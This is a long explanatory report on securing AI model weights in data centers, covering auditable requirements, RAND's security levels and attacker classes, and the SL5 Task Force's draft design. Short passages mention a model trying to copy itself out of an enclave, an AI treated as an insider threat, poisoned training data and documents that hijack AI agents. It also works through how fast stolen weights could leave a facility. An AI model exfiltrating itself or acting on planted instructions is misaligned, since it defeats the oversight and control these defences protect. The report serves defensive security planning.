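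Vague wording is common in this field. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, a set of 12 principles for physical security, includes the rule that controls shall introduce only as much friction for users as the risks require. An auditor would struggle to test that. The same document requires owners to remove default credentials, which an auditor can check by trying to log in with them. The association plans to follow the principles with more detailed best practices.

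### A template for rewriting

A requirement that an auditor can test needs six things:

- Coverage: which machines, networks or files it applies to, and which party is responsible.
- Condition: what has to be true of them.
- Threshold: the number or limit that separates a pass from a fail.
- Evidence: the records that the operator has to keep.
- Checking: how often someone tests it, and who.
- Exceptions: what the operator can exempt, and when the exemption expires.

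Existing guidance already covers parts of this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* gives auditors steps for each control, although some steps still require judgement, such as asking whether a model's risk profile determines how often audits happen. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* calls for assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. A yearly outside audit is reasonable, but network settings need to be checked far more often because someone can change them in a minute.

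Exemptions need an expiry date, which people tend to forget. An operator may exempt a server that is hard to bring into compliance, for a good reason, and five years later it is still exempt because nobody has reviewed it. When an exemption expires, the operator has to justify it again, and the auditor can count the exemptions that are still open.

The next table applies the template to three controls that the two lists lack or leave vague. The numbers are illustrative, and a standards body would need evidence from operators before setting final values.

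| | Management-network isolation | Checkpoint access | Firmware updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every BMC and management switch. The operator is responsible. | Every stored copy of the weights, including partly trained models and backups. The model owner decides who has access, and the operator enforces it. | Servers, accelerators, network cards, switches and storage controllers. The operator is responsible. |
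| Condition | Administrators can connect only through the guarded gateway. | Only the training job and people on a named list can read a copy. Two people have to approve any transfer out of storage. | Every device runs an approved version with the maker's signature. |
| Threshold | No answer to connections from any other network. At most 1 gigabyte a day leaves the building from the management network. | At most 10 people on the list. No unexplained reads, and an alert within 5 minutes if one happens. | Critical fixes within 14 days, or 30 during a training run. Other fixes within 90 days. No unknown versions. |
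| Evidence | Raw test results, traffic totals and a history of rule changes, for 90 days. | A log of all reads, which storage administrators can't alter, for one year. | The version and a digital fingerprint of the firmware on each device, with installation dates. |
| Checking | Weekly at random times, and after every network change. The auditor repeats the test once a year. | Automatically every day. The auditor also reads a dummy checkpoint without warning. | At every startup, every month, and before a server goes to a new tenant. |
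| Exceptions | One named device, for 30 days. | Emergency recovery, for 24 hours. | One named device, for 90 days, renewable once. Then it leaves service. |

The first column closes two gaps in the earlier sample requirement for BMCs. The test now covers every other network, and the history of rule changes should reveal a route that was open only between tests. The auditor still has to check the list of devices against purchase records.

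The daily limit exists because IAPS lists management networks as one way stolen weights can leave. At 1 gigabyte a day, transferring a terabyte would take 1,000 days. An operator that sends its logs to another site might exceed the limit on an ordinary day, and would need a separate route for the logs.

For checkpoints, the hard part is defining an unexplained read. Thousands of servers may need to read the latest checkpoint after each hardware failure, so an alert for every read would be useless. The operator can instead compare reads with the record of restarts and treat any read that doesn't match a restart as unexplained. This would miss a thief who copies the checkpoint during a real restart, unless the operator also checks whether the job read more data than it needed.

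The coverage line matters too. ETSI's storage rule is about "models and datasets", and an operator could claim that a half-trained model is neither.

The firmware column gives operators a longer deadline during a training run, because patching may mean stopping at a checkpoint. Someone other than the operator, such as the manufacturer, has to decide which fixes are critical, or the operator could reclassify an urgent fix as routine when patching is inconvenient. Checking version numbers is a good way to find machines that somebody forgot to update, but it is weak evidence against tampering, because altered firmware can report the version the operator expects.

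Some machines in a big cluster are always broken or offline, so a rule that covers every device could fail every month for reasons unrelated to security. A fairer rule would exempt machines under repair and require them to pass before they rejoin the cluster.

### Finding the gaps with a matrix

Three rewritten controls aren't a baseline, and anyone writing a profile needs a way to notice what is missing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix that sets the parts of an AI system against security objectives. The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. Security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness but weren't in the top ten for importance.

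They suggest four objectives and five components as a starting point, and leave filling in the matrix to a future project. The version below uses ETSI's specification, RAND's baselines for design and operation, and the three rewritten controls. A container packages a program with the software it needs to run.

| | Redundancy | Supervision | Isolation | Identity, permissions and attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
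| Hardware | Move work off failing accelerators | Monitor accelerators' temperature and power | Separate tenants on shared accelerators | Secure boot; firmware updates |
| Containers | None | Detect unusual behaviour in containers | Isolated environments for processing | Packages from vetted repositories |
| Networking | None | Detect abnormal traffic | Management-network isolation | Data exchange only with authenticated parties |
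| Models | Resume interrupted training | Detect attacks made through queries | Secure enclave during processing | Checkpoint access |
| Data | Backups that nobody can alter | Monitor access to sensitive data | Separate tenants' content | Access only as needed |

The redundancy column has the fewest entries, a gap that matters most if the attacker wants to cause an outage. Some of the empty cells may be acceptable, since Gekker and colleagues say that redundant hardware might be impractical outside critical infrastructure, whereas isolation between containers should apply everywhere. With the matrix, the profile's writers at least have to decide which gaps to accept.

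A full column can also be misleading, since four of the five entries under supervision are only recommendations in ETSI's text. The suggested components have no row for buildings, power, cooling or staff, so there's nowhere to put RAND's rule on camera recordings. A profile for a whole facility would need those rows.

### Detection delay, false alarms and coverage

Thresholds for supervision are also the hardest to write. Gekker and colleagues want monitoring standards to specify detection delay, false alarm rate, and coverage in an objectively verifiable form.

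The acceptable detection delay depends on the speed of the attack. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief can copy a terabyte in 80 seconds, so an alert after five minutes is too late. If a transfer machine limits the rate to 1 gigabit per second, the same theft takes over two hours, and after five minutes the thief has less than 4% of the file. The five-minute alert for checkpoints is therefore useful only if outbound transfers are slow and somebody responds to the alert.

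A limit on a monitoring system's false alarms per day is probably more useful than a percentage, because even a low percentage can produce many alarms. A system that checks each of 10,000 servers once a minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would produce 1,440 false alarms a day, or one every minute, and staff would soon stop looking at the alarms.

Coverage is the share of machines or routes that the system watches. A standard needs it alongside the other two measures, because an operator could score very well on both by monitoring a single server. The standard also needs a measure of missed attacks, because a system that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. The auditor can measure missed attacks by staging harmless incidents, such as copying the dummy checkpoint, and counting how many the operator notices.

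This monitoring must not interfere with the training run. Gekker and colleagues ask for safeguards with a negligible effect on training speed, and suggest different limits for different parts of the system. A profile could set a maximum slowdown for each monitoring requirement. Otherwise each operator will decide for itself when security slows training too much.

Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and two of them are co-founders with equity. The paper discloses that the company could profit from more standards and audits, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. The conflict of interest is a reason for some caution about the paper's claims of how urgently the field needs new standards. It matters less for the advice on measurable wording, which readers can judge for themselves.

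### The objection that thresholds age

Any number in a standard can go out of date. According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), AI now develops so fast that "security measures become obsolete before implementation". Gekker and colleagues want measured properties, but they also warn against rigid compliance checklists and want standards to include a way to make decisions about threats that the current requirements don't cover. The 14-day patch deadline above is especially likely to go out of date, because attackers have become much quicker at exploiting new vulnerabilities.

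Thresholds also give operators something to game. An operator could keep 10 names on the checkpoint list while 30 people share those accounts.

These are real problems, but vague requirements have them too. ETSI took the threat analysis for its 2026 specification unchanged from its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023). The specification's main requirements contain no deadlines, percentages or retention periods that could go out of date, but the threat analysis behind them was more than three years old at publication. People can at least see an outdated number and argue about it. Vague wording doesn't prevent box-ticking either, because the operator decides what it means.

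Some thresholds will need revising sooner than others. "No answer from any other network" could remain valid for decades. The 90-day retention period is less durable, because if an intruder stays hidden for four months, the recordings of the break-in will already have been deleted. Limits that depend on the attacker's speed or the size of the model are likely to need revising soonest.

Some of these limits could be formulas. The limit of 1 gigabyte a day is 0.1% of a one-terabyte model, so the profile could set the daily limit at 0.1% of the size of the smallest model in the building, and the limit would change with the models. A formula would also make it obvious that if somebody found a way to compress the weights to a quarter of their size, stealing them would take 250 days instead of 1,000.

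For the rest, a profile could put the conditions in the main text and the numbers in an annex, with the reason for each number beside it. The annex could be reviewed about every six months. ETSI's specification took 29 months from first draft to publication, and a patch deadline that could change only at that pace would be wrong for much of the time it applied.

None of this stops an operator from doing the bare minimum, but random test times, dummy checkpoints and outside severity ratings make that minimum harder to fake. For a first phase, a real minimum at every facility would be a considerable improvement. Fixed thresholds work much less well against an attacker who has read the profile and plans around it.

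## Security levels defined by the attacker

Whether 14 days is a reasonable deadline for a patch depends on who might attack in that time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5.

RAND looked only at ways to steal, copy or imitate the weights of a frontier model, and only at measures that the AI company itself could take.

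### Five classes of attacker

RAND describes each class by the size of its operation. The last column of the table gives the number of attack routes, out of 38, that RAND scored as having more than a 20% chance of success for that class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 10 |
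| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 15 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 29 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 | A year | $10 million | 37 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 38 |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker already has. A crime syndicate starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks, and a state agency can also act under legal cover and intercept communications. RAND warns against judging a state's options by the full price of an attack, because a state can develop a tool once and use it many times.

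Because the classes describe operations, one intelligence agency can run operations in two of them. The top countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of operations get the people and money of the highest class. A data center operator therefore has to estimate which states might want its model weights and how badly they want them.

The third class combines crime syndicates with insiders, who have far less money and expertise but may have a senior researcher's access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A facility that can stop outside criminals but not its own staff hasn't reached SL3.

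### How RAND compiled the attacks and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. It also searched academic papers, government documents and reports of past breaches.

RAND listed an attack route if it found evidence that someone had used the route successfully on a real system. It also listed a route if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that aren't public. The 38 routes range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

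The experts then estimated how likely a single operation from each class was to succeed with each route. They assumed the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it wasn't enough to steal them. Scores run from 1, for a chance of up to 20%, to 5, for more than 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for top-priority state operations.

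RAND used these scores to assign each defence to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the attack it counters. Criminals score 1 for side-channel attacks, such as picking up a machine's electromagnetic signals, and standard state operations score 2, so protection against the simplest of these attacks starts at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case one fails.

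The resulting lists, which RAND calls benchmarks, are cumulative. SL1 consists largely of modern commercial products with sensible settings. SL2 applies standard good practice throughout the organization and adds an outside security test. SL3 is the first level to address insiders, with background checks, fewer people who can reach the weights, and two independent layers of security. It also assumes that some attackers know of software flaws that the maker hasn't discovered.

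SL4 is the first level that requires changes to the building and the machines. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it calls for four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network for all weights except those in production use. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

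### Access to the weights, from SL1 to SL5

The rules on access to the weights show more clearly how the levels differ. Each row in this table adds to the ones above it.

| Level | Who has access | How they can use it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | With a password and a second factor, such as a text message. The system logs each account's access. |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the full development team | On servers only, through the internal network or a secure connection to it, with a hardware security key. |
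| SL3 | At most 100 people running their own code with limited output, 50 working on an isolated network, and 20 able to make copies | Only through an approved method that makes copying difficult. |
| SL4 | No more people than at SL3 | Through specialized hardware that limits the output rate, with a delay for review. |
| SL5 | Nobody without supervision | On a completely isolated network, except for production use. Nobody can recover a lost key. |

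The biggest change for researchers comes at SL3, where even authorized users can no longer read the weights directly. RAND offers three alternatives. Researchers can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run any code they like on a server that returns very little data, or work freely in a room that has no outside connections and that no electronic devices may enter or leave. Much of the existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings would have to change, because it gives full access to the weights.

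Certifying the functions is hard because an engineer can extract all the weights by repeatedly running even a function that returns only one at a time.

For the limited-output server, RAND suggests limiting output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Its example of 400 kilobytes an hour comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. But RAND also suggests giving each researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, for up to 50 accounts. One researcher could then take out 1.2% of the model in a year, and all 50 accounts together 60%.

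The real risk is higher because a compressed or partial copy of the weights may still work well. RAND advises operators to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the stored weights. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take out 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. A profile should therefore limit the server's total output as well as each person's share.

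By this standard, the limit of 1 gigabyte a day suggested earlier for the management network is loose. It would let out up to 365 gigabytes a year, which may be tolerable in a first phase but would be hard to justify in a phase meant to provide SL3.

### What a level adds to a phase

A phase needs a purpose as well as a date, and a security level can provide one. For example, the goal might be that the facility should be able to stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee by the end of the phase. A board, a customer or a regulator can understand that goal, and it gives a reason to include some controls in the profile and leave out others.

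The levels also help set thresholds. For important production systems, RAND suggests installing security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3. This profile's sample requirement allows 14 days for critical firmware fixes, which falls between the two, but its extension to 30 days during a training run exceeds even the SL2 limit. A profile aiming for SL2 would have to shorten the extension or explain what else protects the machines until they are patched.

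Compensating controls are also easier to judge, because the auditor can ask whether the substitute would stop the same attacker. The guarded gateway suggested earlier for old BMCs may pass this test at the lower levels. It fails at SL4 if it runs on an ordinary server, because RAND doesn't trust general-purpose hardware at such a critical point.

However, if a phase is meant to provide SL3, one serious gap should be enough to withhold the label, even if 95% of the controls are in place. Excellent network security doesn't make up for an unprotected copy of the weights on a forgotten server, because a thief needs only that copy.

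RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next. It makes an exception for organizations with only a few years to move up several levels, because they may need to start early on measures that take a long time. A profile's first phase could therefore aim for SL2 or SL3 while requiring designs, contracts and hardware orders for SL4.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already proposed a phase of regulation in which security requirements would tighten as models became more capable, using RAND's SL1 to SL5 as an example.

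### How far to trust the judgements

The levels are based on expert opinion, which was much more divided about the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens and whether limiting a server's output works at all.

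Agreement was stronger on which measures belong in each level than on which ones matter most. This is a problem for a phased profile, which has to decide what operators should do first. RAND does list urgent priorities, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and better protection against insiders. It expected companies to complete most of these within about a year. That list is probably a better guide to the first phase than the order of the benchmarks.

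The scoring rule also understates the risk from repeated attacks. RAND describes attacks that score 1 as likely infeasible, but a score of 1 can mean a 20% chance of success. Even at 10%, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds, but its rule for assigning defences uses the odds for a single operation. The problem is worst at the lower levels, because amateurs and criminals far outnumber intelligence agencies.

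RAND gives different counts of the routes that are feasible only for the two highest classes. The count is eight in the main text, about a dozen in an overview figure, and nine when tallied from the published scores. The difference matters little, but it is a reason not to treat the scores as measurements.

RAND thinks it may have underestimated states, because most advanced attacks never become public. The classes may also be going out of date. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and launch attacks on a larger scale. If so, one person with $10,000 may now be able to do things that used to take ten people and $1 million. The definitions are still usable because they compare attackers with teams of human experts, but someone needs to reassess which real attackers belong in each class.

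### Theft, sabotage and secrets

An operator could reach a high level and still be badly exposed to sabotage. RAND left out attacks such as poisoning the training data because they are unlikely to be part of a theft, but acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity and availability also matters. Some of its measures, such as regularly comparing security software with a clean copy, help against both theft and sabotage.

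Other security measures make an outage worse. RAND's SL5 benchmark puts security well ahead of availability, and gives the example of forbidding staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical production fault.

Later work covers some of what RAND left out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, keeps RAND's top class of attacker but also aims to protect integrity and availability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how used to build models. It uses the same five classes of attacker and budgets, and lists 44 attack routes.

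Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop with 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts rated leaks through people and weak procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence the study proposes is compartmentalization, or dividing up the information so that fewer people know all of it.

Algorithmic secrets have their own security levels, separate from those for model weights. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithms if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. A profile should therefore specify what each level applies to. Calling a data center "an SL4 facility" leaves unclear whether the operator also protects the algorithms or can keep the machines running during an attack.

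### Confirming a level

RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND intended them to help security teams judge their defences, and it accepts that an organization may reach the same goal in a different way. So an auditor can't award SL3 just because an organization meets every item in the benchmark.

Some items would work as audit requirements with little change. An auditor can count the people who can copy the weights, or check that two people approved each change to sensitive code. "General increased capacity", which the security team needs at both SL3 and SL4, is harder to audit. The levels also specify a number of independent security layers but no test for independence. Two firewalls that trust the same administrator account might count as two layers, even though one stolen password could compromise both.

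RAND's outside testing includes a review of the system by an accredited company at SL2. At SL3, an elite outside team gets substantial funding and access to the design and code. But RAND doesn't say what result would count as a pass. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important priorities in AI security, and specifications for top-tier attack tests among the ten most cost-effective.

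The attacker classes could supply part of the missing specification. For SL2, the operator could hire one capable tester, with a budget of $10,000, to spend several weeks trying to reach a dummy copy of the weights. For SL3, it could hire ten professionals for several months, with a budget of up to $1 million, and give one of them an employee's account. The facility fails if the testers reach the copy. If they don't, that is useful evidence of security but not proof, because a different team might have found a way in.

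Hiring testers to simulate the attacker becomes impractical at the higher levels. Few operators would pay 100 people to attack them for a year, and nobody will spend $1 billion on a simulated SL5 attack. Private testers also can't legally do everything an intelligence service can, such as intercepting communications or threatening someone's family. Auditors of SL4 and SL5 would have to rely more on inspecting the design, testing individual parts and checking suppliers. They would therefore need to state on the certificate what they had tested and what they had only reviewed.

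### The EU code and developers' frameworks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also defines security by the attacker. Companies that sign its chapter on the most capable models must set a "security goal" that names the attackers their safeguards should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects.

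Outside criminals and insiders are both in RAND's third class, so a goal limited to them would be close to SL3. But the company decides which other attackers to expect, and two companies could reasonably decide differently. The goal also belongs to the model provider, so a provider that rents its computers needs a contract requiring the data center's operator to plan for the same attackers.

Developers' safety frameworks call for stronger security as a model's abilities become more dangerous. RAND designed its security levels partly for these frameworks, which in 2024 didn't yet have concrete plans for security measures. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection broadly in line with particular RAND levels. Anthropic used its own scale, and applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders from the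 attackers that level covered, whereas RAND's third class of attackers can include a senior researcher. The two companies' levels therefore can't be compared by number alone.

A level in a company's framework is also a target the company has set for itself, so naming the level doesn't show that the company has reached it. Statements by outsiders can be just as poorly supported. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company was meeting SL3, but he didn't cite an assessment. A useful claim would give the date and version of the framework, the facilities and models it covers, and who tested them. SL5 claims deserve the most suspicion, since the task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is aiming to make that level possible only by 2028 or 2029.

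## Two designs against the most capable states

Two designs from 2026 are meant to stop the strongest of RAND's five classes of attacker, a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is for companies that develop frontier models, and covers training, research and use inside the company. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers only buildings that run finished models. Both designs make models harder to steal by cutting most outside connections, which also makes the facilities much less convenient to use.

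### A standard for measures that take years

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort started in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk from that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people. By the following March, its technical track alone had 100, including engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data center companies. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but note that those thanked don't necessarily endorse all of it.

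The attacker has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The main intended user is a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it might accept a network that customers can't reach. This assumption matters because a laboratory that still needs to sell access to the same model will keep a second copy of the weights elsewhere, and a thief will target that copy.

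The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, with entries for 43 controls. Each entry reprints NIST's text, then adds guidance or fills in a blank. For example, NIST's control on access vestibules (pairs of interlocking doors that stop people from following someone in) leaves their locations blank, and the overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the protected area.

Thiergart and colleagues chose 43 controls that take the longest to put in place, such as those involving construction, hardware purchases and staff vetting. These are far too few to secure a building. Later versions will add the rest, starting from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. A companion website, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, already starts from that standard. It also has optional overlays for companies that distrust their construction firms or treat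 their own AI as a possible insider threat, plus two empty placeholders.

The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months isn't long enough to build a shielded hall or redesign a chip, so both have to be ready before the decision. SL3 is much quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that an organization could introduce in six to 12 months. In a phased profile, SL5 would be the last level to become binding, but some of the work for it would have to start in the first phase.

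### A closed network with enclaves inside

The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several buildings, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco. It contains the Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the systems that use the weights directly. These systems are for training, fine-tuning and running the models, and for studying their inner workings.

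Each enclave contains as little software as possible. Developers have to test and cryptographically sign all code before it goes in, and the accelerators run only signed code. Nobody can open an interactive coding session inside an enclave. Researchers and AI models can still try out unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network, so less day-to-day research has to wait for code to be tested and signed.

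A signature shows that someone approved a program, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is safe in combination with others. An attacker who controls the server around an accelerator might run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The firmware could accept only an approved sequence of operations, or developers could merge small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak. It is unclear whether either would work for real training and research. Today's accelerators also lack some of the other security features the draft requires.

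Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so that if one has a flaw or a back door, the other still protects the data. Devices from different suppliers could still contain the same chip or software library, so a profile should require a list of each device's components.

Using two devices also makes the link less reliable, because it goes down if either one breaks and blocks all traffic. If each device works 99.9% of the time, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single device. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to provide backups.

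### Shielded rooms

The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where US officials handle especially sensitive intelligence. Every place with a network path to protected information is a Red Zone, including the researchers' offices. Its walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure that blocks sound. It can't have wireless devices, or windows unless safety codes require them. When an intrusion alarm goes off, someone must respond within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers can't be locked in such containers, so the five-minute limit probably applies to the server halls.

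Shielding around the Red Zone keeps in electromagnetic signals, and power conditioning stops an outsider from learning anything from the electricity supply. Systems that process covered models, the ones a company has chosen for SL5 protection, also need shielded racks. These must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks need to block that much. The requirement affects the cost because every cable and cooling pipe is a possible gap in the shield.

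The rule for cables is less clear. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. The draft's overview applies this to "nearby connections", but the control itself has no distance limit. As written, it would require such conduit all the way from a remote data center to San Francisco, which nobody is likely to build.

The choice of ICD 705 rules also depends on whether a company is worried only about theft or about sabotage as well. Two companies could therefore build to different subsets of the rules and both claim to follow the draft.

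A bigger problem is that the official who accredits the finished building for SL5 is the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this self-certification may not provide meaningful assurance. It wouldn't be much use to a customer either, because the official works for the company seeking the certificate.

### Five personnel tiers

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The table shows the main differences.

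| Tier | Main checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people in charge of weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

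Employees at every level fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have SenL-5.

Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so the rules for entering Red Zones could be a serious problem for a large laboratory. Only people with SenL-5 can enter without an escort, and even someone with SenL-4 needs a continuous one. At least two authorized people must be present at all times. A company with 300 researchers on the network would have to give most of them the highest clearance or have colleagues escort them all day.

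Granting 300 SenL-5 clearances would defeat much of the purpose of having five tiers, since that top tier is meant for people in charge of weights. A profile could solve this by separating permission to work in a Red Zone office from permission to enter an enclave's server hall.

### How slow the connection has to be

The draft also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should still hold if an attacker has taken over the computers inside without being noticed. The limit would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself out.

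A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is the number of bits divided by the connection speed. At 1 gigabit per second, this takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

Thiergart and colleagues tell each company to choose a speed that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and they list the exact threshold as an open question. That threshold depends heavily on how much the thief has to copy. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that a thief needs only a tenth of the full file.

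| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 51 years |
| 4-bit version, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 13 years |
| A tenth of the full size, 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 19 days | 5 years |

An attacker who has years could wait 185 days, so a limit of 1 megabit per second wouldn't be enough unless somebody noticed the transfer. The limit would have to be about 10 kilobits per second for the smallest copy in the table to take five years.

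That is very slow for a laboratory whose AI agents are meant to do research. It allows about 1,250 characters, or roughly 200 English words, a second. If each agent sends 50 words a second, four agents would fill the connection. A connection of 1 megabit per second would support 400 agents at the same rate per agent. Compressing the text would help, but probably not enough for a large laboratory.

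Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a low limit. Systems that need a lot of data can go inside the enclave. The enclave can send out summaries, or omit the text a model writes while working through a problem. The strongest model could send out only the plan for an experiment, for less capable models elsewhere on the network to carry out.

Distillation changes the calculation because the thief needs only the model's answers. At 1 megabit per second, about 4 terabytes can leave in a year, which is roughly a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) if all of it is text. That is plenty to train an imitation. Even 10 kilobits per second allows about 10 billion tokens a year. But the answers go only to the closed network, so the thief would still need a way to get them out. Leaving the model's reasoning out of its answers also helps, since that reasoning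 is probably some of the most useful material for an imitator.

The limit has other weaknesses that a profile would need to address:

- It should cover all copies of a model together. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different part from each and finish in 19 days.
- Small models need something else. A covered model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes and could leave in less than two days at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies need alternative controls if the model isn't much larger than the outputs they have to send.
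- It doesn't apply to drives. Staff have to use encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. For these transfers, security depends on the encryption keys and the people carrying the drive.

The limit also does not protect research ideas. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can leak one, so windowless rooms and staff vetting matter more for protecting them.

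### Vetting, distant sites and hostile data

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge open questions, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. A recruit may have a clean record, and an employer can't check government intelligence files. Companies might need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or a new law. They would also need an equivalent way to screen foreign staff. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring.

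Several people want the government to take a larger role in securing AI laboratories. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that laboratory security should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Government vetting would improve on what companies can do alone, but it wouldn't catch every spy.

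Another open question is how to train one model at several sites. Each enclave has to be in a single building and can't connect directly to another enclave. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether even several encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from a state. Without such a link, staff would have to carry the data on drives.

The draft mentions, as a speculative example, training in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. The delay is a much bigger problem than the amount of data. A full update for a trillion-parameter model might be only about 2 terabytes, but an ordinary training run can't wait a day between exchanges. A company that has already linked its data centers to train one model would have to find a different training method or fit the whole run into one building.

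Incoming data is also a risk, even though the network is closed. Training data could contain examples that give a model a hidden weakness, and a document could contain instructions that hijack an AI agent. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and to have people review anything the screening flags.

People could review only a small part of it. Suppose a company brings in 10 trillion tokens, about 7.5 trillion words, and the software flags 0.1%. Reading the flagged text at 250 words a minute would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. The draft therefore allows companies to review a sample.

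Even with enough reviewers, the screening might not work. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They still require screening, along with research into better methods. Imperfect screening is better than none, but an operator that meets the requirement can't claim to have stopped poisoned data.

Disconnected networks also need ordinary software. A writer in Intelligence Community News explains that programs enter disconnected government networks through approved transfer systems, one-way links and sometimes controlled media. The writer warns that US procurement rules now require less scrutiny of suppliers' software, which makes checks at the boundary more important. An SL5 Network would have the same problem with each update.

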